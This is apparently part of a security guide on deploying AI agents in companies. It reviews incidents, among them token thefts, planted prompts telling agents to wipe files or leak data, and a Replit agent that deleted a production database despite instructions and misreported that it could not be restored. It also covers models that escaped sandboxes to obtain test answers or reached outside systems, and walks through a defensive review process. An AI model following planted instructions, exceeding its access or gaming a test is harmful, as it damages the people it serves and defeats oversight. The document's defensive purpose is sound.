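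How much a limit hinders work depends on the job. A research agent needs the open web, but barring the invoice agent from editing bank details hardly slows the clerk down, because suppliers rarely change banks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging controls by the attacks they stop, the actions they wrongly refuse, and the burden they place on users. A company could apply this by counting the legitimate tasks each limit blocks and giving employees a quick way to request an exception. If one limit produces most of the requests, the company can narrow it before employees look for a way around it.

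## Damage recorded in companies so far

Many of the attacks described so far, such as PromptArmor's theft of a loan estimate through Cowork, were demonstrations. But real companies have also lost data through AI products, and each cause calls for a different limit. In some cases, an attacker stole the access that an AI product held. In others, somebody planted instructions for agents to read, or an agent did the damage without being attacked. The largest published thefts came from stolen access and involved no error by the AI model.

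### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce, and each connection relied on an OAuth token for the company's Salesforce account. Salesloft kept these tokens in its own cloud environment.

An intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025, copied code, and later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, according to findings by the security firm Mandiant published on Salesloft's *Trust Center*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including user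 details, sales opportunities and support cases. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services, so a token for sales records could also lead to systems that Drift had never connected to.

In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September. That count leaves out any companies that were still investigating or preferred to say nothing.

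The attacker used separate software to send ordinary database queries, and Salesforce answered them because the tokens were valid. The attack did not use prompt injection, so it would have worked even if Drift's model had resisted every hidden instruction. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that customers saw Drift as an approved app, but turning it on extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud. Few of them would have listed Salesloft's GitHub account as something that could expose their customer records.

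Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known exports and almost five months after the break-in. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, but many of its integrations came back later. Nobody could take back the exported data, so customers had to search it for passwords and replace each one they found.

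The email tokens did less damage because they opened only the mail accounts specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company. A similar limit on the Salesforce connections, such as access to sales leads but not support cases, would have reduced the loss. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of internet addresses. The attacker's requests came from other addresses, some of them on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If Salesforce accounts had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses, they would have rejected these requests, although an intruder inside Drift's cloud might have been able to send them from there.

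### One employee's permissions at Vercel

In 2026, an attacker used an AI tool's access to break into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. The tool, an office suite from Context.ai, had agents that could build presentations and documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings apparently let an employee grant this access to the company's Google Workspace.

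Trend Micro traces the attack to a malware infection at Context in about February 2026. The attacker got into Context's cloud environment and probably stole users' tokens there. Vercel (2026) confirms that the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. These systems held customers' environment variables, settings where programs often keep passwords and keys. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", a label that prevents a value from being read later.

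Context noticed the intrusion in March, hired a forensic firm, informed one customer and shut down the environment. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably also taken tokens. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens stolen from it, which can keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April, told the affected customers, which it described as a limited subset, to replace their credentials, and closed the incident on 16 October. It didn't say how many customers were affected, but warned that the compromise at Context might affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

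An allowlist of the outside apps that employees may connect to Google Workspace would have blocked the "Allow All" grant. A careful review of Vercel's approved agents would probably have missed the grant, because an employee had adopted the tool even though Vercel was not a customer.

### Planted instructions in the wild

Attackers also try to manipulate agents through what the agents read. In 2025, a hacker compromised the official extension for Amazon's Q coding assistant and planted a prompt telling it to wipe users' files and disrupt their cloud systems, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon said the attack had not affected any customer's resources. The ClawHavoc campaign used malicious skills in a similar way.

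Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages every month, to find out how common planted instructions are on the public web. The researchers looked for known wording, had an AI model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and text meant to keep agents away from a site. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the reader's files. Most of the malicious pages looked like experiments by individual site owners, and the researchers thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

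Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of cases, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Even 132,000 would be fewer than one page in 15,000. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and the search could miss unusual wording. The search also didn't cover email, which is how a planted instruction would most likely reach an invoice agent.

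SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) relays Check Point's finding that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts the company observed. A detection does not mean that an attack succeeded, or even that there was one. Google found that most matches in a simple search were harmless, such as articles that explain prompt injection.

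Suppose a company's employees send 10,000 prompts a day and 1% of them contain a real attack. If the agent follows 0.2% of the attacks, Claude Opus 5's rate on one of the benchmarks, the company would suffer a successful injection every five days. Companies would probably have noticed a problem on that scale, so most of Check Point's detections are likely false alarms, tests or crude attempts that would fail.

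Some attackers do want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor another security company, Forcepoint, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Requiring separate approval for an agent's payments would limit the harm from the sites Zscaler found, even if the agent followed the hidden text.

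### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to agents

A company's supplier can also plant instructions. In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, was sending prompts to AI agents through its official command-line tool. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), his queries to several services began to fail after about an hour of normal use. Some of the error responses contained instructions for the agent to send back information that the queries didn't need: the computer's login name, an email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

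Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the prompts. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high request rate, and promised to stop delivering countermeasures this way. This doesn't fully explain what the developer saw, because even a single request produced the prompt if it carried the official tool's identifier. One other user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

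The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. He had reason to look closely because his work had stopped. If the prompt had arrived with a normal answer, he might never have seen it.

The agent could have collected these details because it ran on the developer's own computer, with his settings and files. A separate environment would have contained much less to collect. Egress control could have blocked an unfamiliar destination, but it would have helped less if the data had gone to an address his company already allowed for its cloud services. Reviewers should therefore treat a supplier's responses as untrusted input, even when the company pays for the service.

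### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the app's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin found out while he was still working with the agent. The agent wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

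Lemkin's instruction could not stop the deletion because the agent had direct access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which would have limited the damage to test data.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords during a routine code review. It couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer. The exposed data included production passwords and tokens for human resources systems, and the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. The only reliable remedy is to replace every exposed password and token, which is harder than restoring a deleted database. Code review rarely requires live passwords, and keeping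 them outside the assistant's environment would have prevented the leak.

A feature that reduces approval prompts caused another leak. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command in a settings file, along with any password the command contains. Publishing the project later can expose that file. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. The exact count is uncertain, because the two groups of secrets listed in InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) add up to only 2,282. The fault lies in the harness, not in a choice the model made. Companies can scan projects for secrets before publication. Deleting the file afterwards isn't enough, because GitHub keeps earlier versions.

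The widest leak of this kind involved screenshots. Developers often ask a coding agent to prove that a change to a screen works, but coding agents work from the command line, and GitHub accepted image uploads for code reviews only through the browser. Some agents therefore posted the images in public repositories. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the research group Glow Labs had found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. The images included customer billing records, unreleased features and a financial firm's withdrawal screen for a named client.

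At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account. The security team missed it because the agent ran on a laptop and posted outside the company's GitHub organisation. The images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the company. At a software vendor, the method spread from one agent to more than a dozen, which saved it as a skill and uploaded over 1,000 screenshots and recordings within a week.

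Glow Labs recommends configuring agents so that they can't work unattended. This safeguard works only if a developer notices that a repository is public, and a developer who wants the screenshots may simply approve. Restricting the agent's GitHub credential to the company's own repositories would be more reliable. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, which such a credential could not have reached.

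### Few large injection losses, and two explanations

No published case shows a large company losing a lot of money or data to a hidden instruction. The simplest explanation is that such losses are rare. Google found mostly crude attempts, current models resist most attacks, and criminals have easier methods. In the Drift case, a single intrusion at Salesloft gave an attacker possible access to 700 organisations without manipulating a model. That case also showed that very large thefts are hard to keep quiet.

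The other explanation is that companies don't notice or don't report successful injections. The way the known cases came to light gives this some support.

| Case | Who found or stopped it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Replit database | The user | While he was working with the agent |
| Alibaba Cloud prompts | A developer whose queries failed | The same week |
| Drift tokens | Salesloft and Salesforce | 12 days after the exports began |
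| Context tokens | Context, with information from Vercel | About a month after Context found the break-in |
| Public screenshots | Outside researchers | While the images were still online |

People noticed quickly when something stopped working, but they took longer to notice data theft because copying data breaks nothing. A successful injection would be even harder to find than the Drift theft, because the requests would come from the agent's usual address and use its usual tools. A company that later discovers a leaked file may never trace the leak to an invoice the agent read two months earlier. Even if it does, it may not publish the cause.

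Poor detection could keep many serious losses from becoming public. Suppose companies detect one in ten successful injections and disclose one in five of those, so that 2% become public. If 50 companies had suffered a serious loss, there would still be a 36% chance of hearing about none of them. With 1,000 such losses, that chance would be practically zero. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Large losses are also more likely to become public than small ones.

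The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence against a wave of large, successful attacks, but weak evidence against dozens of smaller ones or about the risk from any particular agent. Many companies have only recently let agents send mail, change records and run overnight, so most of the record comes from agents that could do less. A reviewer assessing an agent with access to payments shouldn't assume a successful injection is impossible just because no rival has announced one.

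### Whether Sophos's statement still holds

In a 2026 Sophos article, McKerchar wrote that prompt injection had not yet caused a high-profile, widely understood, enterprise-scale catastrophe. He called the threat "still mostly theory" and described the time before such a catastrophe as a warning period.

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes incidents, reported in July and August, in which AI models got into other organisations' systems while their developers were testing them. Two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems, one of which went undetected for months. Meta reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company during a cybersecurity test.

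These high-profile incidents had victims, but no hidden instruction caused them. TechTarget describes unauthorised access but does not describe any company losing its data or having to stop operating. The published record up to early December 2026 therefore still supports McKerchar's statement about prompt injection. The statement would be wrong about AI products in general, because the Drift theft had exposed hundreds of companies the year before he wrote it.

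## A corporate security review from inventory to incident response

Companies that connected Drift to Salesforce could have found out in advance what its tokens could access. Security reviewers should establish this before an agent starts work. They first record who owns the agent, what its task is and which data it needs. Then they work out who outside the company can influence it, what it can do and where it can send data. They set limits, test them and decide whether to approve the agent. They also note which changes would require a new review.

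### Published guidance and its legal force

No single publication covers all these steps. OpenAI's August 2026 guide comes closest, with a checklist of seven first actions for security chiefs, from inventorying agents to planning how to intervene.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most critical agent risks, which it developed with more than 100 experts. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the list as a response to real incidents and names an example for six of the ten risks. Some of the examples, such as EchoLeak, were demonstrations by researchers, so the list is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

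The broadest advice comes from governments. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 it published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of public comments on agent security. Most commenters agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests, which include a version of NIST's guidance written for agents and a standard for how deeply to assess an agent.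 According to ExecutiveGov, NIST plans to issue research and guidance through its AI Agent Standards Initiative.

None of these documents binds a private company. OpenAI's guide is a vendor's advice, OWASP's list is voluntary, and NIST's overview reports what other people asked for. The six agencies say their guidance is general and that nobody should rely on it in a particular case. A company can bind a supplier to any of this advice by writing it into a contract. Laws on health or personal data apply whether a person or an agent handles the data.

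OpenAI and the agencies agree on most of the review, including a list of agents, narrow access, a person's approval before high-impact actions and a tested plan for incidents. They disagree about which work to give an agent. The agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, while OpenAI expects companies to expand an agent's work as they gather evidence that the limits work. OpenAI benefits when companies use agents more, and the agencies lose nothing when a company gives up a useful one.

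The agencies and OpenAI also differ on how far to trust one AI model to check another. The agencies suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. OpenAI accepts such checks as advice, but never as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. OpenAI's caution fits the evidence better, because Claude Code's screening model missed about 17% of overeager actions, and several copies of one model may well miss the same ones.

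### Inventory, owner and task

In this invented example, a company is trying Claude Cowork with 40 employees on an Enterprise plan. An accounts clerk has set up an assistant that runs every Monday at 7 a.m. It reads supplier email and a shared drive, uses a finance plugin to look up open invoices, and emails five managers a report on overdue bills and disputes.

She connected it to her own accounts. Her mailbox holds 60,000 messages, and the drive holds 12,000 files, including salary reviews somebody shared by mistake. The plugin's finance connector can also edit suppliers' bank details. The company lets employees approve tools permanently, and she has done so for the email and finance tools. The only safeguard against the assistant writing to anyone other than the five managers is a line in the task's instructions.

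The review starts with the inventory. OpenAI wants it to include pilots as well as agents in full use, so the assistant belongs in it even during a trial with 40 people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the company should regularly compare its list with the agents actually running and refuse access to any agent not on it. The comparison matters because a list based on what employees report would miss tools like the one a Vercel employee connected without Vercel becoming a customer.

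The reviewers name the head of accounts payable as the owner because she can decide which supplier data the managers need. They notice that the finance system's log shows the clerk's name whether she or the assistant looked something up. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warned NIST that when an agent uses a person's credentials, the company can't tell the two apart in any audit log. The six agencies also want every agent to have its own identity. The company therefore gives the assistant separate accounts in Claude, the mail system, the drive and the finance system. It has to pay for an extra licence, but the security team can later cut off the assistant without locking out the clerk.

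The security team next considers whether the task needs an agent. The agencies advise companies to consider simpler options for repetitive work, including dropping a process that adds little. The finance system can already list overdue invoices, but it can't show which suppliers have complained by email about a late payment or a wrong amount, and the managers want to see the invoices and complaints together. The agent is useful for that part of the job, for which it needs recent supplier correspondence and read access to open invoices and purchase orders. It doesn't need the clerk's other mail or most of the drive.

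### What outsiders can influence and what the agent can do

OpenAI advises reviewers to trace each path from an untrusted input to a consequential action, and to find the control that would block it. The assistant in this review has several untrusted inputs. Anyone who knows the address can write to the supplier mailbox, and fifteen outside contractors can edit one folder on the drive. The finance system stores notes that suppliers type into a web form, so even the company's own records contain text from outsiders. The plugin's developer can also change what the assistant reads by publishing an update.

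OWASP's list helps the reviewers notice risks they have missed. The risk names below follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and the examples apply the risks to the Monday report.

| OWASP risk | How it could affect the Monday report |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A supplier's email gets the assistant to collect confidential prices |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The assistant edits a supplier's record to make a mismatch disappear |
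| Identity and privilege abuse | The assistant opens the salary reviews because the clerk can |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the finance plugin contains hostile code |
| Unexpected code execution | A spreadsheet from a supplier leads the assistant to write and run harmful code |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false figure in last week's report reappears this week |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Little risk while the assistant works alone |
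| Cascading failures | Another program uses a wrong total from the report in its cash forecast |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | A manager trusts the report and approves a fraudulent invoice |
| Rogue agents | The assistant starts negotiating with suppliers about their complaints |

Reviewers checking permissions can easily overlook the fraudulent invoice, because the assistant doesn't need access to payments to cause it. It could do so just by including a convincing sentence in a report that managers have learned to trust.

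Reviewers then list every action the assistant can take. OpenAI points out that approving a familiar service is different from approving everything it can do, and suggests recording the expected effect of each capability. Suppose the finance connector has nine tools, and the report needs only the two that look up invoices and purchase orders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise rating actions by impact, likelihood and how easily the company could reverse them. They want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. By these standards, the tool that edits bank details is the riskiest of the nine. The company can correct the record in a minute, but it may not recover a payment already sent to the wrong account.

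### Access and limits before and after the review

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. So the drive should block the assistant from opening the salary reviews, and the finance system should reject changes from the assistant's account, whatever the model outputs. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a leader of the OWASP project, also recommends rate limits to reduce the blast radius. The assistant opens about 60 messages in a normal Monday run, so the company sets the mail system to block the assistant's account after 200.

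| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Email it can read | 60,000 messages in the clerk's mailbox | Supplier mail from the past 90 days, in a separate mailbox |
| Files it can read | 12,000, including salary reviews | 400 in one folder that outsiders can't edit |
| Finance tools | Nine, including one that edits bank details | Two, both read-only |
| Ways to send data out | Email to any address; web search; network access for its code | None of these; the clerk sends the report |
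| Limits in force | An instruction to email only the five managers | Separate accounts, blocked tools, 200 messages per run, no outside network access |
| Worst completed effect | Sends any message or file to an outsider, or changes a supplier's bank details | Gives the clerk a false report, or one with details the managers shouldn't see |

The assistant now leaves its report in Cowork. The clerk reads it at 8 a.m. and emails it to the managers, which takes perhaps five minutes. She may miss a wrong figure, but she chooses the recipients herself.

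Anthropic offers a single organisation-wide switch for web search, so turning it off for Cowork also turns it off for ordinary chat. The company can accept this in a trial with 40 users. A company with 5,000 users might prefer to leave web search on and record it as a possible way for data to leave, which would make the last row of the table worse.

### Tests with harmless planted instructions

OpenAI wants companies to test safeguards by putting malicious instructions in the content the agent retrieves. The instruction can ask for something harmless but easy to recognise, such as a code word in the report. A tester might send it to the supplier mailbox. If the code word appears in the report, the assistant followed an outsider's instruction. The tester should also check the next Monday's report, in case the instruction stayed in a file or in the assistant's memory.

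A good result in such a test is weak evidence. If the assistant ignores all 20 planted messages, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a model with that failure rate would have roughly a 5% chance of passing all 20. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that results can change with small differences in wording and that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. They write that such weaknesses make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

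Reviewers can learn more by testing the assistant's access limits without the model. A tester signs in with the assistant's accounts and tries to open a salary review, change a bank account and email an outside address. Each attempt should fail, and any that succeeds reveals a hole the company can close. The results don't depend on how a prompt is worded or on variation in the model's responses, but the test covers only the routes the tester thinks of.

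OpenAI lists eight kinds of failure to test, including two that are easy to forget. An agent may repeat an action until it disrupts a service or runs up a large bill, or it may weaken safeguards or the records that investigators would need. The agencies illustrate the second failure with an invented agent that installs security updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The Monday assistant should therefore be unable to change the logs of its own activity.

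### The decision, and three sets of Cowork settings

Under OpenAI's advice, the reviewers could approve the restricted assistant. Under a strict reading of the six agencies' advice, they would refuse it because supplier prices and disputes are confidential. But the agencies also describe phased deployment, in which a company gives an agent little access at first and expands it only if evaluations go well. The reviewers follow this approach and approve the assistant for 90 days, with the clerk sending the report. Any move to automatic sending will need a new decision.

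Administrators still have to turn the decision into settings. PromptArmor has published a guide with three configurations of Cowork for different levels of risk. PromptArmor sells help with such configurations, so it benefits if companies find them complicated, but the guide lists the settings openly.

| | Tier 1: most functions | Tier 2: balanced | Tier 3: locked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and plugins | Allowed | Only those the company has vetted | None |
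| Connectors | Only those the company has added | Only those the company has added | None |
| Network access for the agent's code | Allowed | Sources of software packages and approved sites | None |
| Permanent approval of connector tools | Not restricted | Off | Off |
| Web search | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The Monday report needs a plugin and connectors, so the company starts from Tier 2. It also turns off web search, which even Tier 3 doesn't do. Because Tier 2 turns off permanent approvals, the unattended 7 a.m. run will probably wait until the clerk arrives if the finance connector doesn't label its tools as read-only.

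Some settings depend on others in ways that an administrator wouldn't guess. PromptArmor found that plugins need skills, and skills need a code execution setting labelled as applying to chat. An administrator who turned that setting off to restrict chat could disable the finance plugin in Cowork. The guide is also inconsistent about browser use in Tier 3, which its overview marks as limited but its list of disabled features rules out entirely. PromptArmor last updated the guide on 12 June 2026, almost four weeks before Anthropic let scheduled tasks run in its cloud with every device offline, so the tiers don't address whether to allow this.

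### What the security team can see

Security teams have several records of what Cowork does, and each has gaps.

| Record | What it shows | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Activity export through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data | Tool calls, files read or changed, and whether a person or an automatic rule approved each action | Sends nothing until an administrator sets it up; only metadata for sessions started on the web or a phone |
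| Compliance API, on Enterprise plans | Prompts, responses and tool calls, with the user's verified identity and the time | Doesn't cover every way of running Claude Code |
| Endpoint monitoring | Activity inside the virtual machine on an employee's computer | In beta on macOS and Windows; doesn't cover cloud sessions |
| Anthropic's audit log | Doesn't cover Cowork, according to Harmonic Security in September 2026 | The whole of Cowork |

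Published advice on the Compliance API conflicts because the product changed. Geordie AI's *Six practical security and governance steps for adopting Claude Cowork* says Cowork isn't in the API yet, which was once correct. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced the addition as a beta for Enterprise customers. Kaur (2026), in *Claude Cowork Security Risks*, dates general availability to 26 August, and Harmonic Security reversed its earlier advice in its September update. Anthropic's current administrator guide lists Cowork sessions on the web, desktop and mobile apps as covered. A company that rejected Cowork earlier in the year because it couldn't retrieve session records should reconsider it.

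According to the guide, administrators can use the API to retrieve the history of sessions that run on employees' own computers, but they can't delete it centrally. In organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the API returns only the most recent 30 days. That would cover four or five Monday reports, so an investigator who learned of a problem after two months would find no record of the first bad run.

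The Monday assistant runs in Anthropic's cloud because it needs nothing on the clerk's computer. The company therefore gives up endpoint monitoring and relies on the Compliance API. The session record shows that the assistant requested an invoice, but the finance system's log shows what that system returned. OpenAI recommends combining such sources so that responders can connect the person who started the work, the agent, the tool it used and the result. Responders can easily match the records here because the assistant has a separate account.

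These records also contain sensitive data. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the export always includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, and it can include the details of commands. If every security analyst can read the export, the monitoring system may expose supplier prices that the company protects in its drive. OpenAI advises keeping the details of each decision while removing as much content as possible.

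Recording an assistant's actions doesn't prevent them. Nightfall's security product documentation, *Claude Cowork (OpenTelemetry)*, describes the export as monitor-only. The team can get an alert within minutes of the assistant sending a file, but by then someone outside the company may have it.

### Stopping a task and revoking its access

Suppose an alert arrives at 7:20 because the assistant has tried to read far more mail than usual. OpenAI warns that ending the task, the natural reaction, may leave the agent's access intact, just as shutting down Context's server didn't cancel the stolen tokens. Ending the task in Cowork doesn't notify the finance system. If an attacker has copied a one-hour token that the finance system issued at 7:00, the token will work for another 40 minutes, long enough to copy 24,000 records at ten a second.

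The reverse also holds. Revoking the token doesn't stop work already under way, such as a large export that the finance system accepted at 7:19. Responders therefore need to do both, in roughly this order:

1. End the running session and pause the schedule, so that the task doesn't start again next Monday.
2. Revoke the assistant's tokens for mail, the drive and the finance system, and prevent it from getting new ones. Some services also issue a longer-lived token that can obtain replacements, and responders have to cancel that too.
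3. Check that each service now rejects the old tokens, and cancel any jobs it has already accepted.
4. Find out what the assistant read, sent or changed, and remove planted text from the mailbox, saved instructions and earlier reports.

OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest access that contains the problem. Because the assistant has its own accounts, the team can cut it off completely while the clerk continues to work. If the assistant had used the clerk's accounts, the team would have had to either leave the access open or lock her out.

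An incident's severity depends on what changed, what is still active and whether other agents may have the same problem. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow steps that people have approved in advance, such as suspending one account, and leave ambiguous cases to people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly suggest rules that reduce an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly.

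OpenAI also recommends practising before an agent gets much autonomy. For the Monday report, the team could pretend that the finance plugin has been compromised and time how long all four steps take. The drill can also reveal, before a real incident, if nobody on duty knows who can revoke a finance token.

### Evidence that reviews reduce harm

Neither OpenAI nor the six agencies report whether companies that follow their advice have fewer incidents. They base their recommendations on established security practices and on cases where a lack of those practices caused damage. This reasonably supports individual steps. For example, Replit's agent could not have deleted a live database if it had lacked access to it, and a reviewer who listed the agent's permissions would have had a good chance of noticing that access.

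Even a thorough review of a plugin's code before September 2026 could have left a company exposed to Plugin4Shell, because agents could install different code from what was reviewed. A review also can't cover an agent that the security team doesn't know about.

A company can test how well its reviewers find faults. For example, its security team could prepare a test deployment with ten deliberate faults, such as a folder that outsiders can edit or a token that never expires. If the reviewers find seven, the company knows which three kinds of fault its process misses. The test doesn't measure whether reviewers would find faults that nobody thought to plant, but it is better evidence of how well they work than a completed checklist.

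Thorough reviews also take time. At two working days each, 60 agents would take 120 working days. OpenAI's advice to start with the agents that could do the most damage therefore addresses the team's limited time as much as risk. For example, an assistant that can edit bank details needs review before one that summarises public news.

### Responsibility between vendor and customer

OpenAI says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, even when a provider runs the platform. The provider's share of the security work includes keeping customers' data separate and protecting the credentials it stores. Under this division, Anthropic would be responsible for a break-in at its own cloud, and the company would be responsible for leaving the bank details tool switched on.

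Many incidents involve both sides. In the Drift case, Salesloft lost the tokens, but its customers had decided how much Salesforce data those tokens could access. OpenAI's division of responsibilities helps a company assign security work, but who pays for a loss depends on the contract, which the company's lawyers should read as part of the review. OpenAI suggests asking outside vendors for their threat models and past security audits when the company first takes them on.

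Vendor terms can also depend on settings. Anthropic's agreement for US health data covers Cowork only after the customer applies a particular configuration, which prevents Cowork from running in the cloud. A hospital that wanted its own version of the Monday report would have to run it on an employee's computer.

A vendor's terms can change after a company approves an agent. PromptArmor reported on 9 June 2026 that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs from its new Fable model for 30 days, even for customers whose existing agreements ruled out retention. A company that approved an agent because the vendor stored nothing would have had to reconsider that approval before switching to Fable.

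The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. For the Monday report, the head of accounts payable could sign a sentence accepting the remaining risk of a false report. Without it, the clerk who set up the assistant would probably get the blame for a decision she had no authority to make.

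### How long an approval lasts

The six agencies give a hypothetical example of an approval that nobody revisited. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, and inherits enough access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions appear to come from a trusted agent.

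Products now change much faster than most companies review them. PromptArmor listed at least 42 changes to Claude between 28 April and 29 May 2026, or about nine a week. It sells a service that tracks such changes, and some matter little for security, such as a dashboard for connector performance that it listed in June. But suppose one change in 100 affects what the Monday assistant can reach. At nine a week, there would be roughly 120 changes in three months, and the chance that at least one of them mattered would be

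1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70%.

So the 90-day approval would probably be based on outdated facts before it expired. Someone could read each week's changes, which would take an hour and a half at ten minutes each, and reopen the review only for those that affect the assistant. This would be far more practical than repeating the entire review every week. The same reading covers every Cowork agent in the company, so the time spent per agent falls as the number of agents grows.

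Other changes come from inside the company, and no vendor will announce them. The owner of the Monday report should request a new review if:

- the finance connector gains a tool, or an administrator unblocks one;
- someone outside the company gets permission to edit the folder it reads;
- the managers want the assistant to email the report by itself;
- the task moves to a different model or from the cloud to an employee's computer;
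- another agent or program starts using the report as an input.

The owner could easily miss the last of these because the assistant itself doesn't change. A colleague in treasury connects a forecasting tool to the folder where the clerk files the reports, and an error that used to mislead five managers now affects how much cash the company borrows.

Sotiropoulos warns companies not to assume that assurance is "one and done". Some parts of an approval last longer than others. The mail system's limit of 200 messages will still apply after Anthropic replaces the model, but the company can infer little about the new model from the results of the 20 planted messages. Reviewers can make an approval last longer by basing it on limits the company controls and by rerunning the sign-in tests automatically each week. If the assistant's account can suddenly open a salary review, the security team should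 suspend the Monday run until someone finds out why.
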